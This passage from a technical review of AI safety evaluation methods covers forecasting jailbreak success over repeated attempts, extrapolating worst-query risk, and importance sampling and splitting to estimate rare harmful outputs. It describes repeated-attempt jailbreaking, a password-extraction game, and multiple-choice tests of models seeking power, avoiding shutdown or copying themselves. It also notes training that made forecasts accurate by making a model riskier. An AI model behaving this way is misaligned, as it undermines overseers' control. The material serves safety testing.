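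Some requests may also have no chance of success. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method behind SABER to their own data, a single Beta distribution did not fit both the requests that succeeded almost every time and the many that rarely or never did. So they added a separate group with p exactly zero, although it is impossible to tell from 100 attempts which requests belong in it.

Very different assumptions can fit the same results from a short test. Under every assumption in the next table, 20% of requests still have no success after 100 attempts, and 10% have none after 1,000.

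| Assumption | 100 attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exponent stays at 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1.3% |
| The exponent rises by 0.25 with each tenfold increase | 20% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.04% |
| 5% of requests can never succeed, and the rest shrink to a third with each tenfold increase | 20% | 10% | 6.7% | 5.2% |

At 10,000 attempts, the predicted success rates are all between 93% and 97%, and a tester may not care which is right. At a million attempts, the predicted shares of requests that have still not succeeded differ by a factor of more than 100. Kazdan and colleagues could check their predictions only up to 10,000 attempts, and they acknowledge that large AI companies need predictions for several orders of magnitude more. They suggest a simple power-law fit may work better for a company that can collect far more data.

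All of these methods also assume that p stays the same across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who use earlier replies to improve the next attempt. Such attackers can raise p during the attack, so a forecast based on independent attempts may be much too low.

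## Forecasting the riskiest query in a deployment

Forecasts of ASR@N start from a fixed list of requests that an attacker repeats. A developer about to release a model also has to worry about queries that aren't on any list. The riskiest of a million new queries may be far more likely to cause a failure than any query in a test of a thousand. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, published a method for forecasting how risky that query will be.

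### Learning from queries that didn't fail

Recording only whether each reply was harmful can hide large differences in risk between queries. Among 1,000 queries that all got harmless replies, one may have a one-in-a-billion chance of eliciting a harmful reply and another a one-in-200 chance. The second is a warning even though its reply was harmless. Jones and colleagues therefore measure this chance, called the elicitation probability, for every test query and study how the highest values grow with the number of queries.

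Measuring small probabilities by sampling is slow, since a query with an elicitation probability of one in a million would need millions of replies. In most of their experiments, the researchers instead chose a harmful text in advance and calculated how likely the model was to write exactly that text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without generating any replies. The result understates the chance of a harmful reply, because other wordings could convey the same information.

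For some tests they used the probability of one revealing word, given that the model had already written the words before it. This probability is higher and takes just as little compute to calculate, but an attacker can exploit it only where the service lets users write the beginning of the model's reply. In a smaller experiment, they also sampled replies and counted how many contained the revealing word anywhere. This comes closer to measuring real harm but takes much more compute.

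### Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

The method forecasts three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. In a misuse test, it describes the most effective jailbreak that anyone sends.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%. It counts only queries that produce the behaviour routinely.
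- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure, now with a separate elicitation probability for each query: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can all be calculated from one curve. A query is the "one-in-n query" if only one query in n has a higher elicitation probability. Its elicitation probability is the forecast of worst-query risk among n queries. If the one-in-5,000 query has an elicitation probability of exactly τ, the behaviour frequency is 1 in 5,000. To calculate aggregate risk, a program draws n random queries from the curve, using measured values for common queries and forecast values for those too rare to appear in the test, and puts these values into the formula.

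### A line through the ten highest scores

A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for the one-in-1,000 query but none for the one-in-a-million query. To extend the curve, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p and has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so extending a line of scores never gives a probability above 100%.

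They take the ten highest scores in the test and pair each with S, the share of queries that score higher. In a test of 1,000, the highest score counts as roughly one in 1,000 and the tenth highest as one in 100. Ordinary least squares then fits a line to the ten points:

log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast for the one-in-n query:

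Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The corresponding elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))). The paper prints the formula with −b instead of +b, which is a slip.

Suppose the one-in-100 query has p = 10^(−6) and the one-in-1,000 query has p = 10^(−4). Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, and the line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. (The real method would use ten points.) Extending it gives:

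| One query in | −log p | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |

With each tenfold increase in n, −log p shrinks by a third, so −log p follows a power law in n. Without the second logarithm in the score, a straight line for log p would repeat the hundredfold rise in p between the first two rows, giving 1% at one in 10,000, 100% at one in 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% at one in a million.

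The same line gives the other two measures. About one query in 2.6 million has an elicitation probability of at least 10%, which is the behaviour frequency for that threshold. If the line held for all queries, the average elicitation probability would be about 1.3 in a million. A deployment of a million queries would then have a 74% chance of at least one failure, even though its riskiest query would probably fail only several percent of the time. About nine-tenths of the expected failures would come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, most of which a test of 1,000 queries would not include.

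The worst query can be riskier than forecast. Even if the line is exactly right, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of n queries exceeds the one-in-n value, because on average one query will. The worst query exceeds the one-in-20n value only 5% of the time. For 100,000 queries in the example, using that value instead raises the forecast from 1.7% to 8.9%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same reasoning for any threshold. If a share f of queries have an elicitation probability above τ, the chance that at least one of n queries does is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Its experiment used 7,725 queries, 30% for evaluation and 70% as the deployment, so the deployment was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set. If a tester estimates f by counting, the formula gives zero whenever no evaluation query exceeds τ, which is the case the line of Jones and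 colleagues is meant for.

### Why the scores might follow a straight line

The argument for a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest or lowest of many values. One of its central results, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the highest of many independent draws from the same distribution. Under fairly general conditions, and after suitable rescaling, it follows one of only three types of distribution as the number of draws grows. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that the highest score is at most x is

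e^(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the probability of exceeding it is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is −x/β + μ/β. This is a straight line in x.

The line describes the highest score in a group, but single scores also follow a straight line. When x is high enough, the chance that the highest of m scores exceeds x is about m times the chance that a single score does. The logarithms of these two chances differ by roughly the constant log m, so if one is a straight line in x, the other is too.

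The theorem doesn't determine which of the three types applies to language models. Jones and colleagues use the way models improve in training as a reason to expect a Gumbel distribution. A model's loss on a text is −log of the probability it gives that text, and the log of the average loss falls roughly linearly with the log of training compute. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, with n in place of compute. If it behaves the same way, the highest ψ will rise linearly with log n.

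The paper presents this analogy as intuition. Even a Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee a straight line in practice. For example, the highest of many normally distributed scores also tends toward a Gumbel distribution, but the normal tail is curved at any depth a test can reach. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on how well it predicts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse tests, the researchers chose 10 chemical and 9 biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries on each topic, and the researchers removed any that already contained the revealing word. They divided the rest into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then used each test set to forecast the worst-query risk in its deployment set and compared the forecast with the actual maximum.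 They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

The misaligned-action tests used 107 multiple-choice questions, each with one option in which the model seeks power, avoids being shut down, or copies itself or important information elsewhere. Here the queries varied in their system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The elicitation probability was the chance that the tested model picked the misaligned option.

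Jones and colleagues also fitted a log-normal baseline, which assumes that ψ follows a normal distribution across all queries. It uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole test set, so its forecast of the extremes comes mostly from ordinary queries. The table shows the factor by which a forecast was typically off, converted from the average errors that the paper gives on a logarithmic scale.

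| Forecast | Line through ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

The average error, a factor of 47, is large, though it falls to between 16 and 29 with 1,000 test queries. According to the paper, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average error describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten was 86%. Most of the probabilities were so small that even large relative errors were small in absolute terms, and the average absolute error was below two percentage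 points.

The direction of the errors matters more for safety. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, while the log-normal baseline did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. A perfectly accurate line would do so about 63% of the time. The line's forecasts therefore leaned high, which is the safer error. On the individual misaligned-action questions, only 24% were too low.

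The baseline makes huge errors on behaviour frequency because a moderate error in the tail's probabilities becomes a much larger error in how common a given probability is. In the worked example, the one-in-a-million query has only about four times the elicitation probability of the one-in-100,000 query, so a fourfold error in probability becomes a tenfold error in frequency. For misuse, averaging the line's forecasts over many random test sets reduced its typical error on behaviour frequency from a factor of 6 to 2.4. Much of the error evidently came from which queries happened to be in the test set, but a developer with a single test set can't average it away.

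The errors on misaligned actions were small partly because some cases were easy. In the harder cases, where no test prompt had made the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned option, the typical error in worst-query risk rose to a factor of 1.5 for the line and 1.9 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score. The researchers also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended use.

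A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku measured behavior closer to real harm. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those with the revealing word. The line's forecast of worst-query risk was typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the deployment's riskiest query would be no worse than the test's. In some cases, the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the deployment. The line correctly forecast a value above 50% in three-quarters of these cases and underestimated the risk in the rest.

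Sampling this many replies takes a lot of compute. Because only the ten highest scores affect the line, Jones and colleagues suggest that testers could stop sampling early from queries unlikely to produce one of those scores. Importance sampling might reduce the compute further.

They also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a fixed testing budget. A cheap model can write many attack queries, while an expensive one can write fewer but better ones, so they forecast which would find the riskier query. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In these tests the forecasts again tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

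### From 90,000 queries to a billion

Nobody has validated the method at the scale of a real deployment. The largest deployments in the worst-query tests had 90,000 queries. The aggregate-risk tests went up to 500,000 queries, but these were drawn repeatedly from the same 100,000. Checking a forecast for a billion queries would require measuring the elicitation probability of each one, which Jones and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive. They expect the method to extend to such scales because the extra distance looks small on a logarithmic plot.

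Errors in the slope grow as the forecast extrapolates further. The next table shows the effect of changing one number in the worked example, the elicitation probability of the one-in-1,000 query, by a factor of about three in each direction.

| Measured p, one-in-1,000 query | Forecast, one in 100,000 | Forecast, one in a billion | How rare a query with p above 50% is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.003% | 0.3% | 15% | 1 in 4 trillion |
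| 0.01% | 1.7% | 45% | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| 0.03% | 6.1% | 72% | 1 in 42 million |

The last row predicts that about 24 of a billion queries will fail more often than not, while the first row predicts that almost certainly none will. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

In Anthropic's summary of the paper, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how the method can fail. In summer, many lakes have a warm upper layer of nearly constant temperature above a sharp drop, which measurements from the upper layer alone would miss.

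The tests also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. In a real deployment, attackers adapt their queries to the model, and users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues did not test the method under such changes, but they suggest continuing to measure after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, refit the line as queries arrive and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This would reduce the extrapolation and base the forecast on current queries.

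### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the method's errors come from. They prove that, for a large test set, the forecast score minus the highest score in the deployment is approximately

noise + curvature − missing kinds of query

The noise comes from random sampling. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity varies. It has a 5% chance of being rarer than one in 20,000 and a 5% chance of being more common than one in 330. On average, the logarithm of its rarity is higher than the method assumes, so the fitted scores rise too fast and the forecast tends to be too high. With ten scores, this bias exists at every deployment size and grows as the forecast extrapolates further. It probably helps explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues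 tended to be too high. Assigning slightly different rarities to the ten scores can remove the average bias but not the randomness.

Curvature makes the forecast too high if very high scores become scarce faster than the line implies, and too low if they become scarce more slowly. Unlike the noise, this error depends on the model and the behaviour being measured.

The third source always makes the forecast too low. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that easily makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted through them describes only ordinary queries. Fitting a better curve won't help if the ordinary queries carry no information about the unusual ones.

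A change in the mix of queries after the test has a similar effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can differ very little by two common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, because a handful of new queries barely changes those measures. They also tested a shift in a game where users try to extract a password from a model. When the test and deployment prompts came from the same mixture, the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 60. When the test contained only the mildest type of prompt and the deployment only the others, the typical error rose to a factor of about 5,000, and nearly all forecasts were too low.

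### Eleven models, all underestimated

The May 2026 version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* stressed that forecasts tend to be too high, which errs on the side of safety. The revised version adds evidence of forecasts that are too low on prompts written by real people.

Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 English prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They based each prompt's score on the probability that a model's reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive words. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random samples. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast fell furthest short, the true maximum ranged from 5 times the forecast for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model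 to 246 times for the 27-billion-parameter one. This gap did not steadily grow or shrink with model size in either family.

These results are less damaging to the method than they first appear. Each forecast used only 44 test prompts, whereas Jones and colleagues used at least 100. The "ten highest" were therefore nearly a quarter of the test and hardly extreme. The figures also come from the deployment size at which each model's forecast was worst. Finally, an offensive first word is very different from a catastrophic failure.

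Larger tests changed the direction of the error. For the smallest Qwen model, on a somewhat broader set of flagged prompts, the average forecast for offensive words in a deployment ten times the size of the test was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. With 5,000 test prompts, the average forecasts for three other scores, including reply length and toxicity, were also too high. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some scores have a natural maximum that the line goes above, but their checks didn't confirm this. A developer therefore can't assume that if forecasts were too high for one behaviour, they will be too high for another, or for the same behaviour in a test of a different size.

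### Training a model to fail predictably

Since part of the forecasting error depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test set, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error. They aim to produce a model whose worst failures fall on the line extrapolated from a small test.

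They built two settings in which a rare, risky kind of input was usually absent from the test. One was the password game, in which a small Qwen model had instructions never to reveal a secret password. Each test had 44 prompts and each deployment had 891, and only 0.32% of the prompts came from a program that had searched for effective attacks. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, reducing the typical error from a factor of about 57 to a factor of 1.8. Training the model to reveal the password less often cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

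The other setting was a simulated grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to perform the task better reduced it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also applied a statistical correction to the forecasts, the reduction was a factor of 52 with the new method and 26 with ordinary training.

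Both settings are artificial, and the researchers designed them so that the original forecast would be too low. The training also requires a deployment-sized set of queries, so it is most useful to a developer who can collect one such set and later wants reliable forecasts from many small tests of similar queries.

### Accurate forecasts of unsafe models

If a model has a 50% chance of revealing its password on every query, its riskiest query in a billion is no worse than its riskiest in a hundred. The forecast would be exact, but the model would be useless at keeping a secret. Training that rewards only accurate forecasts can push a model toward this behavior, because raising the risk of the test queries can close the gap between forecast and actual risk as effectively as lowering the risk of the other queries.

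Schwarzer and Niekum saw this happen in early runs of the password game and then added a rule that blocks any adjustment meant to raise a query's risk. The table shows the average squared forecast error and the typical probability that the riskiest new prompt would reveal the password.

| Model | Squared forecast error | Riskiest prompt's chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 2.9 | 11% |
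| Early training, no safety rule | 0.33 | over 50% |
| Early training, with safety rule | 6.36 | 3 in a trillion |
| Final training, with safety rule | 0.070 | 1 in 10^40 or less |

Training without the rule made the forecast much more accurate but the model more dangerous. Adding the rule to the same early training procedure made the model far safer but the forecast less accurate. Only the final procedure, which drew a new random split at every step, improved both safety and forecast accuracy.

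Training can also make a model more predictable by breaking it. When the researchers first trained on the toxic WildChat prompts, the forecast improved in all twelve runs, but in the cases they checked, most of the models' replies consisted of asterisks. A gentler procedure that kept the model close to its original behaviour still cut the squared error on those prompts by a factor of 3.2, and the model answered ordinary questions normally.

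A low forecast may not mean a model is safe if the score measures only part of the harm. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by revealing the password a few words later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token, while the trained model never revealed it.

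## Measuring the probability of very rare outputs

The simplest way to measure a failure probability is to sample many outputs and count the failures. An estimate accurate to within about 10% needs about 100 failures. If the failure probability is one in a million, that takes about 100 million samples, and a judge has to check every one. Tests that find no failures only put an upper bound on a probability this small, and extrapolating a line through the highest scores only forecasts it. Researchers who simulate rare events in physics and engineering can instead make the event happen more often, then correct the estimate for that change.

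Most methods measure only one of two probabilities. The elicitation probability is the chance that a model's output to one particular query is a failure. The mean failure probability is the average of that chance over a whole population of queries. If a model running at temperature 0 always gives the same reply to the same query, every elicitation probability is 0 or 1, but the model may still fail on one query in a million.

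### Sampling from a substitute

In importance sampling, the tester draws from a substitute distribution in which failures are common and gives each failure a weight that cancels the change. Let P(x) be the probability that the real model writes the output x, and Q(x) the probability that the substitute does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. After k draws from the substitute, the estimate is

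p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

To measure a probability over a population of queries, the tester uses the same formula, with x as a query and P as the distribution of queries.

Suppose the real model fails once in a million outputs and the substitute fails 10% of the time, with every failing output 100,000 times as likely as under the real model. Each failure then gets a weight of 10^(−5). A thousand samples from the substitute contain about 100 failures, so the estimate is 100 × 10^(−5)/1,000 = 10^(−6), which matches the real model's failure rate. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Getting the same precision from the real model would take about 100 million samples.

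In practice the weights vary, and the more they vary, the noisier the estimate. The ideal substitute would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the real model. Every weight would then equal p, and a single sample would give the exact answer, but building this substitute requires already knowing p. A carelessly chosen substitute can be far from this ideal, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences compound. If one model gives every token a probability 10% higher than the other does, their probabilities for a 100-token reply differ by a factor of almost 14,000.

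### How a substitute can miss failures

The formula gives the right answer on average if the substitute can produce every failure that the real model can. Suppose half of a model's failures are in English and half in French, for a total p of one in a million. A substitute produces the English failures 10% of the time but never produces the French ones. A thousand samples then give an estimate of about 5 in 10 million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 6 in 10 million. The true value is 10 in 10 million, but nothing in the sample shows that the French failures are missing.

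A substitute that produces the French failures once in a million samples satisfies the condition but hardly helps. A thousand samples have only a 0.1% chance of including such a failure. If one does turn up, its weight is 0.5 and the estimate is about 500 times the true value. The average over many such tests is correct only because a few very high estimates offset all the low ones.

A common precaution is to draw a fixed share of the samples from the real distribution. If the share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the enormous estimates. But 100 samples from the real distribution will almost never contain a one-in-a-million failure, so the typical estimate is still too low.

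*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) measures an error of this kind. The researchers had a small story-writing model continue a fixed prompt and used a classifier to score each story for toxicity. Two methods that rely on a substitute, both tuned to stories scoring at least 5, estimated the probability of such stories to within 3% and 8% of the reference value. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples, the reference probability rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000, but the estimates rose only to about 12 and 11, which is 58% and 61% too low. A developer who broadens the definition of harm after a test could make the same mistake by reusing the old samples.

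### The first measurements on language models

Research on this problem in language models started with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They measured the probability that a model's next token would be one particular token, given a random input generated by a program. The model ran at temperature 0, so the probability was over inputs.

The models were tiny, with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. From each set of results they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method 2^16 (65,536) runs of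 the model, too few to expect even one hit from plain sampling.

Two of their four methods used importance sampling. Both made inputs more likely if the model gave the target token a high score, s(x). In the more flexible version, the substitute was

Q(x) proportional to P(x) × e^(s(x)/T)

where a lower T concentrates the samples on the highest-scoring inputs. The program explored this distribution by a random walk that changed one token at a time, so it could find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The simpler version treated each position in the input separately.

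The other two methods extrapolated from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The better one split the model's final activation for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the target token. The method treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

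On average, both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than both extrapolation methods. The simpler importance-sampling method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. The weaker extrapolation method, which fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than always guessing the same number.

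Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that cause the failure. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that produces a given code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Extrapolation might also lead to new ways of making models safer, whereas training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to training it on the failures the search found, which developers already do.

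Applying these results to real products is difficult. A single token is easy to filter out, but the failures that matter usually involve long replies or a series of actions. Importance sampling over queries also requires P(x), which is known exactly when a program generates the inputs but not when users write them. A developer with a log of real messages can avoid needing P(x) by choosing the sampling rates, in line with what Williams and colleagues suggest. For example, if a filter flags 1% of the log as risky and the developer checks every flagged message and one in 1,000 of the others, each failure found among the others counts as 1,000 failures in the estimate.

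### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting avoids the substitute by reaching the rare event in stages. Suppose each output has a score, and a failure is any output that scores at least 6. The probability of a failure is the chance of scoring at least 1, times the chance of scoring at least 2 among outputs that reached 1, and so on up to 6. If each of the six chances is 10%, a failure has a one-in-a-million probability. With 1,000 independent samples at each stage, 6,000 samples in all would give a relative standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million samples for the same precision.

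To get 1,000 samples at each new stage, the program discards the low-scoring samples, copies the rest and randomly changes the copies without letting their scores fall below the threshold. Text is hard to change slightly, because changing one word can alter everything. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore apply splitting to activations, which can change by any amount. They fit a distribution to activations from ordinary inputs and use it to guide the random changes. The score is the target token's lead over its strongest competitor, so the last stage ends when the lead reaches zero.

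Like Wu and Hilton, they measured a probability over a population of random inputs, using the same models, distributions and target tokens. Importance sampling often found no hits for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. Extrapolation from paired activations usually overestimated the probability, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting gave estimates centred closer to the true probability, but they varied more from token to token.

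Which method does better depends on how the tester scores errors. Wu and Hilton's formula penalises an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high. Extrapolation scored better than splitting under this formula because its errors were mostly overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one- and four-layer models and about as well as extrapolation on the two-layer model.

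A difference in scoring may also explain why importance sampling did best in 2024 but fell behind splitting here. Wu and Hilton's formula gives an infinite score to an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a correction fitted to the true probabilities. A tester who doesn't know p can't make this correction. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates with a formula that stays finite at zero.

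The researchers compare accuracy but don't report how many samples splitting saves. Splitting takes more computing than extrapolation because its stages have to run one after another. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text, and the fitted distribution can be wrong in its tail. The researchers trace some of their worst underestimates, mostly on hexadecimal inputs, to such a mismatch. Even the "true" values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of 48%.

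### Testing for five nines

A reliability of 99.999%, which engineers call "five nines", means one failure in 100,000 attempts. Measuring that failure rate to within 10% takes about 10 million plain samples. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of samples needed for school mathematics problems. They used nine templates, each with blanks for names and numbers that can be filled in about 100,000 ways. A model answers each problem several times and fails if its most common answer is wrong or tied. The method therefore measures the probability of failure over a population of queries, using a majority vote instead of a single reply.

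The method works because failures cluster. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35.

The program starts by filling in the blanks uniformly at random. After each of ten rounds, it makes the values that appeared in failures somewhat more likely. This way of learning a substitute distribution is called the cross-entropy method. The program then mixes the learned distribution with the original uniform one and weights each failure as in ordinary importance sampling. The table shows how many times more problems uniform sampling needed for an equally precise estimate when the mixture was 10% uniform.

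| Model and template | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 156 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 0 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional, as the next largest at this setting was 17-fold. More votes usually increase the saving because they remove random slips and leave the problems that a model consistently gets wrong. On template 4, Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were spread out, so there was little to learn. Using a single reply per problem, as most users get, would probably also reduce the saving.

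The method has not measured a failure rate as low as one in 100,000. The lowest rates that Kim and colleagues highlight are around 0.03%, or 99.97% reliability. Some models never failed on some templates, and for those the researchers reported an upper bound of 5.3 failures in a million. That bound meets the five-nines standard, but it comes from counting a million results without a failure and doesn't use importance sampling.

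The cross-entropy method also needs failures to learn from. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, ten rounds of 10,000 problems have a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the substitute never changes. Kim and colleagues measured the savings in simulated tests. They stored 16 to 40 answers to every problem in advance and drew from those, which let them repeat each test 100 times and confirm that the confidence intervals were reliable.

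### Making an unsafe copy of the model

For a single query, the substitute can be an altered version of the model itself, as in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which measures elicitation probabilities. The researchers first tested how often repeated sampling reveals harmful replies at all by sending five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The table compares one reply per request at temperature 0 with 10,000 replies at temperature 1.

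| Model | Harmful reply at temperature 0 | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be false alarms, because even a judge that rarely errs can make several mistakes over 10,000 replies. If the judge errs about equally often on all five models, Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms explain only a small part of the other four models' figures.

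To build the substitute, the researchers steer the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations as it writes. The numbers come from the difference between its average activations on safe and unsafe examples. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but the replies may be so unlike the real model's that the weights vary wildly. Two other settings keep the substitute close to the real model. One blends the two models' token probabilities. The other switches back to the real model after the first few tokens. From then on the probabilities are identical, so the weight stops changing. The cross-entropy method chooses all three settings, using a tenth of the requests.

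The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would have a 5% chance of containing a harmful reply. The method also did at least as well as plain sampling on two other faults, flattery and made-up facts.

The evidence is weak for much rarer failures. The reference values come from 10,000 plain samples per request, so a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears once on average. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful reply, where the method would be most useful. Some published estimates are below one in a billion, and nobody has checked them by sampling.

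The method also shows that similar queries can have very different elicitation probabilities. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the rewording that scored highest. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the gap, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner. Assessing a population of queries therefore requires many such measurements. They could also improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful text.

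### Giving promising replies more samples

Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method measures the elicitation probability of one query. Steering changes how a model writes, but this method leaves the model unchanged and selects which of its partly written replies to continue. It comes from a 1996 method for simulating how proteins bind.

Suppose the model starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, the program pauses and sorts them into a risky group of 2 that look as if they might turn harmful and another group of the remaining 98. It then randomly picks 50 replies from each group to continue, with repeats allowed. The 50 in the risky group share its total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and the 50 in the other group share 0.98, or 0.0196 each. The model continues all 100, and the program regroups them at the next pause. At the end, the program adds up the weights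 of the harmful replies to estimate the probability of a harmful reply.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program groups the replies, though bad grouping makes it noisier. In the best versions, the program grouped replies by the model's activations at first and switched later to the judge's score for the text so far, because the first few tokens rarely show where a reply is heading.

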